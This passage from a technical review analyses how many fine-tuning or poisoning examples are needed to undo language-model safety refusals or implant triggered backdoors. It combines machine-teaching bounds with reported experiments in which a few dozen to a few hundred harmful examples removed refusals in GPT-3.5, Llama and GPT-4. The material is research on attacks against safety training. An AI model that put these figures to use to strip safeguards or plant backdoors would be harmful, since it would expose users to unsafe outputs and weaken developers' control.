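|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | no | 1 | $\lceil \lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 \rceil$ | $\lceil \lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/\tau_{\max} \rceil$ |
| Exact weights | yes | 2 | $2\lceil \lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2/2 \rceil$ | $2\lceil \lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2/(2\tau_{\max}) \rceil$ |
| Decision boundary | no | – | 1 | 1 |
| Decision boundary | yes | – | 2 | 2 |

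With $\lambda = 1$ and a target of length 3, the SVM needs 9 examples and logistic regression needs 33 when neither has a bias. With a bias, the formulas give 10 and 34, though the true minimum could be one lower in each case. None of these numbers depends on how many weights the learner has.

To see where the SVM's number comes from, look at the balance of forces at the minimum. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero with strength $\lambda\theta^*$, and the examples have to cancel that pull exactly:

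$$\lambda\theta^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad 0 \le c_i \le 1.$$

The factor $c_i$ is 1 while the learner has a loss on example $i$, and 0 once $y_i x_i^\top\theta^*$ exceeds 1, where the hinge loss is flat. Multiplying both sides by $\theta^*$ gives $\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ on the left and a sum of $n$ terms on the right, each at most 1, so $n$ must be at least $\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$. For logistic regression the largest possible term is $\tau_{\max}$, the maximum of $t/(1+e^t)$, so each example can contribute at most slightly more than a quarter as much.

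This is a special case of a general lower bound in the paper, in which the penalty acts as a prior, favoring some weights over others before the learner receives any data. Here the prior favors weights of zero. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the prior, so the teacher needs more examples to outweigh it.

The bound doesn't constrain ridge regression because its labels can be any number, so the teacher can move the weights as far as needed with one example by setting its label beyond the target. Suppose there is one weight, the target is 2, the input is 1 and $\lambda = 1$. A label of 2 gives a weight of only 1, but a label of 4 gives the target weight of 2. The teacher has to know $\lambda$ to choose this label, since with $\lambda = 3$ the same label gives a weight of 1. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who is unsure of $\lambda$ can't teach the exact target with any finite dataset.

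The two classifiers need only one example if the teacher needs to produce the right decisions but not exact weights. Doubling or halving all the weights leaves every decision the same, so the teacher can aim for a very short vector in the right direction, for which the penalty is almost zero. This works because the learner starts with no preference between decisions. A safety-trained model already has a learned preference, which the teacher has to undo first.

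### Moving the penalty to the trained weights

Now let the penalty measure the distance from the safety-trained weights $\theta_0$, which then act as an anchor. Liu and Zhu do not treat this case, and the derivation below is an original illustration, not a published result. The learner minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - y_i x_i^\top\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2,$$

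and no input is longer than $R$. A positive score means "refuse" and a negative one "comply", so an example of compliance has $y = -1$.

At the minimum $\theta^*$ the forces balance as before, except that the penalty now pulls back to $\theta_0$:

$$\lambda(\theta^* - \theta_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad 0 \le c_i \le 1.$$

Each term on the right has a length of at most $R$, so the whole sum has a length of at most $nR$. Therefore

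$$n \ge \frac{\lambda \lVert\theta^* - \theta_0\rVert}{R}.$$

The learner needs more examples when the anchor is stronger or the target is farther from the starting policy, and fewer when each example changes the policy more.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $\lVert\theta_0\rVert = 5$ and $R = 2$, and a request points in the same direction as $\theta_0$, so the model refuses it more firmly than any other request of the same length. To reverse that decision, the weights must move more than 5 units against $\theta_0$, so $n$ must exceed $5/2$, which means the teacher needs at least three examples. The best two examples are inputs of length 2 along $\theta_0$, both labeled "comply". They move the weights 4 units and reduce the component along $\theta_0$ from 5 to 1, so the model still refuses.

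A third example of the same kind is enough. The component falls to −0.5, where each training input scores exactly −1 and the hinge loss reaches zero. The new weights are $-0.1\,\theta_0$, so the learner reverses its decision on every input, including those the teacher never showed. It also refuses whatever it used to answer, which an attacker would not want. This side effect occurs because the weights can change along only one direction.

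Uncertainty about $\lambda$ matters less here than it does for exact weights. A teacher who knows only that $\lambda$ is at most 2 can reverse the decision with six examples.

The three examples may be copies of each other. Liu and Zhu also allow copies and count each one, and their smallest datasets for classifiers without a bias consist entirely of identical items. If we count only distinct examples, one is enough in all of these cases, provided the dataset repeats it often enough.

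Copies help only because the loss is a sum. Training programs usually average over the examples instead, and the balance becomes $\lambda\lVert\theta^* - \theta_0\rVert \le R$, which doesn't depend on $n$. With the numbers above, the weights can't move more than 2 units, so no dataset, however large, reverses the decision. If $\lambda$ is below 0.4, a single example is enough to reverse it. This kind of anchor therefore either blocks every dataset or fails against one example, and doesn't raise the number of examples an attacker needs.

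### Without a penalty, repetition is enough

The usual fine-tuning objective has no penalty for moving away from the starting weights $\theta_0$, though some developers add one. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed a penalty on the squared distance from those weights as the standard baseline for adapting image classifiers, and some defenses use the same idea. Without a penalty, only the size and number of the steps keep the learner near $\theta_0$.

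Suppose the learner starts at the same $\theta_0$, sees one example of length 2 along $\theta_0$ with the label "comply", and takes gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step moves the weights by $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The component of the weights along $\theta_0$ is 0 after 25 steps and −0.2 after the 26th, which reverses the decision. The learner stops moving after the 28th step, when no loss remains.

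More examples of the same kind reduce the number of passes in proportion, since what matters is the total number of examples processed:

| Examples | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 13 | 2 |
| 26 | 1 |

Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a penalty. If the learner takes only ten steps, two examples bring the component down to 1 and three take it below zero, as with $\lambda = 1$. Ten steps of size 0.1 give a total training time of $t = 1$, and the matching penalty is $\lambda = 1/t$.

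In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) established this correspondence for linear regression with very small steps. Both methods fit strong patterns in the data more fully than weak ones. For a direction in which the inputs have variance $s$, ridge regression goes a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the way to the unpenalized solution, while gradient descent stopped at time $t$ goes a fraction $1 - e^{-ts}$. With $s = \lambda = t = 1$, the fractions are 50% and 63%. They prove that when $\lambda = 1/t$, the stopped learner's expected squared error in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. Their learner starts at zero, but a change of coordinates turns zero into any other starting point.

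For neural networks, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, give a bound that includes both effects. It applies to squared loss with the anchored penalty above, and it limits the distance from the starting weights to a constant times

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

Without a penalty this equals $t$, and with unlimited training it approaches $1/\lambda$. Ten units of training time without a penalty therefore give the same bound on movement as unlimited training with $\lambda = 0.1$.

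A limit on the number of examples does little without a limit on the number of passes over them. When OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of passes, they controlled the one setting that could make up for a small dataset.

### How far passes can replace examples

The exchange in the table is clean because the training example points in the same direction as the request whose answer the teacher wants to change. Suppose the training input still has length 2 but lies at 60 degrees to $\theta_0$. After 15 steps the loss on this example is zero, but the component along $\theta_0$ has fallen only from 5 to 3.5. The learner has memorized the example but still refuses the request along $\theta_0$, and further passes change nothing.

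If we add a second input that lies 60 degrees to the other side, the sideways movements cancel, the weights move straight back along $\theta_0$, and the decision reverses at the 26th step. Repeating one example never reverses it, however many passes we make. Extra passes can therefore replace examples that push the weights in the same direction, but they can't supply a missing direction.

Experiments with language models have given mixed results on whether repeating examples helps. The strongest case for repetition comes from Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained base models on long worked solutions to problems and kept the number of updates fixed, so fewer examples meant more passes. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 128 passes over 400 examples beat a single pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points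 on three tests of mathematics and science.

Gains leveled off once the model had memorized its training data, and the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, then got worse. Part of the benefit came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. After one pass over the large dataset, the model finished only 24% of its answers, compared with 89% for models that had made 32 passes over fewer examples. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the underlying cause as an open problem.

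Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single mathematics problem. The model's score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Before step 100, the model was already solving the training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps.

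The "one example" here was a single problem, but the learner made 1,024 attempts at it in every step, and each attempt was new text for it to learn from. The base model could already carry out most of the solution. For some of the other problems the researchers tried, much of the gain may have come from fixing the format of the answers. The result is good evidence that one prompt can bring out an ability a model already has, but weaker evidence about the effect of training on a single fixed prompt and response.

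Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a case where repeating examples was less effective than training on more distinct ones. They fine-tuned a model on number sequences that a copy of the same model had written after being told to love cats. The sequences never mention cats, but the fine-tuned model can pick up the preference. The researchers used LoRA, in which a setting called the rank limits the directions in which training can change each weight matrix. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences produced less of the preference than two passes over 25,800, although the 40-pass schedule processed nearly eight times as many examples.

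In that experiment the model could reproduce its training sequences within a few passes. Feng and colleagues suggest that adding new examples, unlike repeating old ones, makes the set harder to memorize, until learning the common pattern becomes the simpler way to fit them all. Overturning refusals probably lies between these cases. The training examples show compliance openly, unlike the number sequences, but the test requests differ from those in training.

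### A teacher who watches the learner

So far the teacher has prepared the whole dataset in advance. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) let the teacher choose each example after seeing the effect of the last one. (This is Weiyang Liu, not the Ji Liu of Liu and Zhu.) The learner takes one gradient step per example, and the iterative teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that brings it to the target. This number depends on the training algorithm as well as the model, so it can differ between optimizers for the same classifier.

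Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the example that the teacher is considering. After a step with learning rate $\eta$, the squared distance to the target is

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1} - \theta^*\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta_t - \theta^*\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 - 2\eta\,(\theta_t - \theta^*)^\top g.$$

The middle term measures how difficult the example is, and the last term measures how useful it is, meaning how well the step it causes points towards the target. At each step, the teacher picks the example that minimizes the right-hand side. In experiments, this teacher tended to start with easy examples and move on to difficult ones.

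The convergence result is easiest to follow when the teacher can construct any input up to length $R$. A linear learner's gradient always points along the input, so the teacher builds an input along the line from the current weights to the target, and the step shortens the remaining distance. If the loss function guarantees that every step shortens the distance by at least a fixed factor, the learner gets within $\varepsilon$ of the target after a number of examples proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For instance, if each example halves the distance, a learner that starts 5 units away gets within 0.01 after 9 examples and within 0.0001 after 16.

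One example may suffice if the inputs can be long enough. In the hinge-loss illustration, an input of length 51 along $\theta_0$ moves the weights 5.1 units in one step, which reverses the decision. *One-shot Machine Teaching* (2022) studies this single-example setting for learners that use gradient descent on a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum.

A greedy teacher, which always chooses the example that brings the learner closest to the target in the next step, is not optimal. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018) looked for the shortest sequence of examples from given starting weights to given target weights, treating the problem like steering a vehicle in the least time. This is the fine-tuning question with an exact target. On three small regression problems, the greedy teacher of Liu and colleagues needed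 219, 241 and 310 steps, while their method needed 151, 153 and 259. The faster routes look like detours because they pass through weights from which later examples have more effect. A greedily built dataset can therefore be more than 50% longer than necessary, even when the teacher knows everything about the learner.

Lessard and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of very small steps, at least one fastest route stays within a two-dimensional plane, however many weights the learner has. Like Liu and Zhu's table, this result gives no reason to think that larger models need more examples just because they have more weights.

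Someone who holds the weights can choose examples this way, but a customer who has to upload the whole dataset first can't. Liu and colleagues also designed teachers with access only to the learner's outputs, and these still usually beat random examples, though the teacher with full access was the fastest. Order also mattered, since ordinary training on the examples the full-access teacher had selected was slower than following its sequence.

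### What fails in deep networks

All of these results depend on the score being linear in the weights. A deep network is only roughly linear, and only near its starting point:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Where this holds, the anchored bound still applies, with the gradient $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)$ replacing the input $x$ and $R$ becoming the length of the longest such gradient. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that the anchored penalty limits the gap between a network and its linear version, but the guarantee loosens as training continues. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning did not always stay in the linear range. Their main experiments use RoBERTa base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on classification tasks. When the task was to judge whether film reviews are positive, the gap grew as the penalty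 weakened, then narrowed when they removed the penalty.

The same experiment shows why the distance in the bound is hard to estimate. Without a penalty, the trained weights ended up 2.52 units from the start and the model classified 91.6% of reviews correctly. With $\lambda = 10$, they moved only 0.34 units and accuracy was 91.2%. Weights that were about as accurate therefore existed much closer to the start than the ones ordinary training found. For the same reason, we can't determine how far a model had to move to lose its refusals by measuring how far it moved.

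Penalties can also have the opposite effect to what the bound suggests. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a stronger pull towards the starting weights made the hidden preference easier to transfer. At the highest rank they tested, models trained on 10,000 sequences barely acquired the preference without a penalty but acquired it strongly with a well-tuned one. They tentatively suggest that a penalty favors simple changes, and that loving cats is a simpler change than memorizing thousands of sequences. The one-direction illustration has no competing changes, so a penalty can only hold the learner back. If complying with requests in general is a simpler change than complying with a few particular ones, a moderate penalty might not protect refusals either, though these experiments did not test that.

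The optimizer matters too. A convex loss with a penalty has one minimum, which any sensible method finds, but a deep network can reach different solutions on the same data. When Feng and colleagues trained for 30 passes over the 10,000 sequences, the preference transferred with AdamW, a common optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent. It did transfer with plain gradient descent when they used 100,000 different sequences and the same number of steps.

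The theory also gives the teacher abilities that an attacker lacks. An attacker can't construct an arbitrary gradient, because the inputs are texts and only some gradients can be produced by a text. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this with a teacher who can rescale examples from a fixed pool but not change their direction. The logarithmic result still holds if the pool contains enough directions, but the teacher needs more examples as the pool gets less varied. Their only test on a deep network avoided the main difficulty, since they taught just the final, fully connected layers of an image classifier and kept the features from the earlier layers fixed.

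An attacker also doesn't know the target weights, which the teachers with full access need to choose their examples, so the best dataset is harder to compute. But the attack succeeds with any weights that overturn the behavior, so the examples only have to bring the model to the nearest such weights.

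## When the original safety data is still present, and when it is not

So far the learner has trained only on examples that the teacher supplied. This is what happens when a customer fine-tunes a finished model. The developer's safety data shaped the starting weights, but the new training run leaves that data out. In data poisoning, the teacher instead plants documents on the web for a developer to collect. The developer trains on those documents together with everything else it has gathered, so the teacher's examples compete with the original safety data.

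Let $D_0$ be the original data, with $N$ examples, and let $D$ be the $n$ examples the teacher adds. In data poisoning, the learner minimizes its loss on $D_0$ and $D$ combined. In fine-tuning, it first trains on $D_0$ to get the weights $\theta_0$, then continues training from $\theta_0$ on $D$ alone. Both procedures train on $D_0$ and $D$, but the teacher can need thousands of times more examples when $D_0$ is still included while training on $D$.

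### A lower bound that grows with the original data

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, prove a lower bound on $n$ for a learner that keeps its original data. The learner minimizes its average loss plus a penalty $\gamma\, r(\theta)$ on the weights, and the teacher wants it to end at particular target weights $\theta^*$. Pick any rival weights $\theta$. The teacher then needs

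$$n \;\ge\; \frac{L_0(\theta^*) - L_0(\theta) + N\gamma\,[\,r(\theta^*) - r(\theta)\,]}{\max_{x,y}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta^*; x, y)\,] + \gamma\,[\,r(\theta) - r(\theta^*)\,]},$$

where $L_0$ is the total loss on the $N$ original examples and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example.

The numerator is the target's disadvantage relative to the rival. Its first part, $L_0(\theta^*) - L_0(\theta)$, is how much worse the target fits the original data, summed over all $N$ examples. The rest is the difference in penalty, multiplied by $N$ because the learner adds the penalty to an average loss, whereas the bound uses totals.

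The denominator is the most that one added example can narrow the gap. It is the sum of the largest amount by which any single example can favor the target over the rival and that example's share of the penalty. If $n$ such contributions add up to less than the handicap, the rival has a lower total than the target, and a learner that finds the minimum will not end at the target. Every rival gives a valid bound, so the strongest bound comes from the rival that makes the fraction largest.

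The numerator is a sum over the original data, while the denominator doesn't depend on $N$. Suppose there is no penalty, the target's loss on the original examples is on average 0.5 higher than the rival's, and no single example can favor the target by more than 5. Then the teacher needs at least one added example for every ten original ones, or 1,000 for a dataset of 10,000 and 100,000 for a dataset of a million. As long as the original dataset grows with similar examples, the bound sets a minimum ratio of added to original examples.

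### How close experiments come to the bound

Suya and colleagues compared the bound with the number of examples their own method added to attack linear SVMs. On the Adult dataset, where the model predicts whether a person has a high income, the goal was to make it label a chosen low-income group as high-income. On two image datasets, MNIST 1–7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish), the goal was to raise the overall error rate.

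| Dataset and goal | Original examples | Lower bound | Examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first group | 15,682 | 1,667 | 1,866 |
| Adult, second group | 15,682 | 1,831 | 2,097 |
| Adult, third group | 15,682 | 1,863 | 2,163 |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% errors | 13,007 | 874 | 1,737 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% errors | 13,007 | 3,850 | 5,458 |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% errors | 13,007 | 4,904 | 6,192 |
| Dogfish, 10% errors | 1,800 | 15 | 32 |
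| Dogfish, 20% errors | 1,800 | 45 | 89 |
| Dogfish, 30% errors | 1,800 | 83 | 169 |

On Adult, the method used 12% to 16% more examples than the lower bound, so it was close to optimal. On Dogfish, it used about twice as many as the bound, so either the method used more examples than necessary or the bound is too low. The number of added examples ranged from 2% to 48% of the original data, so no single threshold applies across tasks.

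The researchers calculated each bound for the model that the added examples produced. The comparison therefore shows how efficiently they reached that model, but other models might serve the same goal with fewer examples. For instance, the model's accuracy on the second Adult group had already fallen from 100% to 0.7% after 60% of the added examples, about 1,258, although the bound for the final model was 1,831. Similarly, an attacker who only wants a harmful compliance rate above $\phi$ can aim for any model that exceeds it, including one that needs fewer examples.

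### Without the original data, only the anchor is left

When $N = 0$, the total loss on the original data is a sum over no examples, so it is zero for every model. The penalty term in the numerator is also zero because it has $N$ as a factor. The numerator is therefore zero, and so is the bound. The teacher still needs some data to change the model, but the original examples no longer set a minimum amount.

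A fixed pull towards the starting weights doesn't vanish, because its strength doesn't depend on the number of examples. Suppose the learner minimizes its summed loss plus the anchored penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$. Comparing the target with a rival as before gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{L_0(\theta^*) - L_0(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert\theta^*-\theta_0\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2\right)}{\max_{x,y}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta^*; x, y)\,]}.$$

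This extension and the anchored bound for the hinge loss are both original calculations. They agree when $N = 0$ and inputs have norm at most $R$, because rivals just short of the target on the line from $\theta_0$ raise the extension's bound to $\lambda\lVert\theta^*-\theta_0\rVert/R$.

In the earlier illustration, with $\lambda = 1$, $\lVert\theta_0\rVert = 5$ and $R = 2$, three examples reversed the model's decision. If the training set also includes the original data, as $N$ requests of length 2 along $\theta_0$, all labeled "refuse", the teacher needs $N + 3$ examples, $N$ to cancel the original ones and three to overcome the anchor. With 10,000 original refusals, the count is 10,003. A developer who controls the fine-tuning run can therefore raise the count above three by mixing safety data back in.

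### Two other limits on the share

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which target weights a teacher can reach at all at a given ratio of added to original data. At the target, the gradients of the original and added examples must cancel, or training would move the weights away again. For logistic regression without a penalty this requires

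$$\frac{n}{N} \;\ge\; \frac{\langle \theta^*, \nabla \bar{L}_0(\theta^*) \rangle}{\tau_{\max}}, \qquad \tau_{\max} \approx 0.2785,$$

where $\bar{L}_0$ is the average loss on the original data. The numerator is the strength with which an average original example pulls the target weights back towards zero. One added example can push the other way with a strength of at most $\tau_{\max}$, the same limit that set the count for logistic regression in the results of Liu and Zhu. If the original pull is 0.1, the teacher needs at least 0.36 added examples per original one, or about 3,600 for a dataset of 10,000.

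For linear classifiers, this reachability threshold is exact if the teacher can construct any input, meaning that some added data produces the target above the threshold and none does below it. For neural networks, exceeding the threshold is necessary but does not guarantee that the target can be reached. Least-squares regression has no threshold, for the same reason that ridge regression needed only one example, so a tiny share of added data is enough.

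For five image classifiers, Lu and colleagues calculated thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 added examples per original one. They used the two-class formula, which predicted their results better than the limit they proved for many classes. The proved limit is about 4 times lower for the smaller datasets and 11 times lower for the largest. Here too, reaching the exact target weights took much more data than causing most of the accuracy loss. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the target weights cut accuracy by 71 percentage points and had a threshold of 1.15. Adding 0.1 examples per original one cut accuracy by 64 points.

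Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how much poisoning even the best defense could withstand. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs $n_0$ clean samples to get a prediction right, no defense can tolerate more than about $N/n_0$ poisoned samples in a training set of size $N$. The conjecture does not specify the constant factor in this limit. It assumes that the adversary can remove samples as well as insert them, and knows the distribution of the clean data.

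If a learner needs 300 samples to learn a task and the training set has 30,000, it can tolerate at most on the order of 100 poisoned samples. With that many, a random draw of 300 would contain one poisoned sample on average, so even the most efficient learner could not reliably get clean data. A behavior that takes few examples to learn is therefore harder to poison, as long as plenty of the original examples remain.

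The conjecture is proved for three classification problems:

- The learner can already sort inputs perfectly into $k$ groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of $k$ samples, and poisoning a share of about $1/k$ defeats any defense.
- The learner has to memorize the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of $m$ samples, and the share is about $1/m$.
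- The inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud, spread equally in all directions around an unknown center.

The conjecture is unproven beyond these cases. It would give an upper bound, guaranteeing that some adversary can succeed with about $N/n_0$ changes. Suya and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the number of examples any teacher needs to reach a target. Both bounds grow in proportion to $N$.

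### A near-constant number of documents in pretraining

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether only the proportion of poisoned documents matters, in which case a model trained on twenty times as much text would need about twenty times as many. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. To create a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior set off by a trigger, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

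Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. No model learned it from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. During training, the backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents regardless of model size.

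In another experiment, the researchers took three checkpoints of one 6.9-billion-parameter model, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each further on poisoned data alone at the same learning rate. After four poisoned batches, all three had learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The fourfold difference in earlier clean data had no visible effect, as one would expect if past data can counter new training only through its effect on the weights.

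Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. They varied the number of harmless instructions in the training data from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of triggered examples needed hardly changed. In a formula fitted to the results, this number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, a quantity that rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 over that range.

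*SilentCall* (2026), a study of tool-using models, likewise found that whether a model learned a trigger depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. In its summary of the pretraining study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors, such as bypassing safety guardrails.

### Why the share did not matter

These results are consistent with the lower bound, although they seem to contradict it. The bound's numerator measures how much worse the target fits the original data than a rival does, and a model with a backdoor fits that data almost as well as a clean model. The trigger phrase doesn't occur in the clean text, so producing gibberish after it doesn't raise the loss on any clean document. If the target and the clean model have the same loss on the original data, the difference is zero for any $N$. The bound could then grow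 only if there is a penalty on the weights and the backdoor requires larger weights.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a result of this kind for classifiers that compute a weighted sum of features. If the clean data leaves at least one feature unused and the trigger activates it, the clean examples don't constrain that feature's weight. Enough poisoned examples then implant the backdoor however much clean data there is, so their share of the training set can shrink towards zero as the clean data grows. How many are enough depends on the complexity of the class of classifiers and the target success rate.

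Memorization capacity is the number of sets of irrelevant inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on normal data. If it is zero, a backdoor that changes only the answers to such inputs is impossible. Large language models presumably have plenty of this capacity.

Refusals are different because the original data contains examples of them. A model that complies with every harmful request has a high loss on every refusal in the training set, so the handicap grows with the number of refusals, but not necessarily with the rest of the data. In the recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* reports, two million examples of coding, mathematics and conversation add little to the handicap of a model that answers everything, so the relevant $N$ is probably closer to the eleven thousand safety examples.

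The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues doesn't test this directly. They varied the number of ordinary instructions, which don't oppose compliance. Refusals do oppose it, at least where the model fails to distinguish triggered from untriggered requests, but the researchers always included exactly as many refusals as triggered examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the number of triggered examples needed would change with ten times as many refusals.

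Their follow-up tests offer some indirect evidence that opposing examples weaken a learned behavior far more than unrelated ones do. In one, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo had learned to answer in German after a trigger. Further training on about 100 German questions with English answers, which directly oppose the behavior, reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%. In another, Llama had learned triggered compliance early in fine-tuning, and it took around 100,000 harmless examples to nearly eliminate the behavior. The tests used different models, behaviors and end points, so the thousandfold gap doesn't measure how much more effective opposing examples are.

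Proportion should matter most when all the clean data counteracts the change. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied such a case by corrupting a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining text and measuring how much worse the model predicted clean text. There was no trigger, so every clean document counteracted the damage. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$.

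A simple argument gives an exponent of $a = 2$. A small share of corrupted text shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the shift, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. The researchers attribute this to rare examples with an outsized influence. They did not hold the number of corrupted documents fixed while adding clean text, so the study cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

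Adding clean data can even strengthen the behavior that the other training data teaches. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular name. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written without the instruction for prompts with other names or none, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared. Using twenty times as many lists from the German-instructed model, without the ordinary ones, raised the rate to at most 4%.

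Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists don't reveal whether the German goes with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. A penalty on change favors the task, which is the stronger feature. Ordinary lists show the same task without the trait and leave the name as the only explanation. In their regression model, the share of the trait that the student shows when the name appears is

$$\frac{1}{1 + b/n + b/(a + qN)},$$

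where $n$ counts the poisoned examples, $N$ the clean ones, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The constants $a$ and $b$ express how strongly the penalty resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $b = 1{,}500$, the share is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean ones with $q = 1$. With $q = 0$ it stays at 3%, and in the experiment general instruction data in place of the ordinary lists indeed produced no German.

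This effect needs a trigger, since the German responses disappeared when the prompts did not include the name. The untriggered refusals in the Llama experiment may have provided a similar contrast and helped the model tie compliance to the trigger. When the goal is compliance with every harmful request, there is no trigger for the model to single out, so refusals in the training data only work against that goal.

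## How many examples it took in experiments

When a finished model trains only on new examples, the original safety data no longer sets a minimum on how many are needed to overturn its safety behavior. Experiments have found that a small number is enough. After training on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered almost 90% of harmful requests. In a recent study, training on 100 harmful examples raised that rate above 95% in all five models tested. Ordinary task data weakens safety behavior much less, even with thousands of examples.

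### From ten examples to a thousand

Three groups published the first counts in October and November 2023. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 and 100 explicitly harmful examples, then tested them on 330 harmful requests that did not overlap with the training data. Ten examples raised the harmful compliance rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20 in fees. The rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. Ten other examples with no overtly harmful content raised the rates to as high as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

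In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight open chat models from five organizations, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful examples. All eight began to answer harmful requests. The researchers estimated that those 100 examples undid safety training that had used about 100,000. They tested refusals with 200 requests from three categories of harm missing from the training data, so the models had not simply memorized answers to similar questions. The training data contained only single questions in English, but the change carried over to longer conversations and to French and Chinese.

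In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4, then the most capable model available, on 340 examples. The rate at which it complied with harmful requests rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The model stayed about as capable as before. Its score on a broad test of knowledge, for example, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, well within the one-tenth loss that Hossain and colleagues allow. The safety test had only 59 requests, so the 95% confidence interval for the final compliance rate runs from 86% to 98%.

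The 340 examples mentioned in the paper's abstract were the full dataset that Zhan and colleagues had prepared, and GPT-4 did not need that many. When they trained it on random subsets, about 30 examples brought the rate of harmful answers close to 100%. More of the answers were only partially harmful than with the full dataset, meaning that the model answered but also tried to dissuade the user. The researchers counted such answers as harmful, so a stricter rule would give a lower rate.

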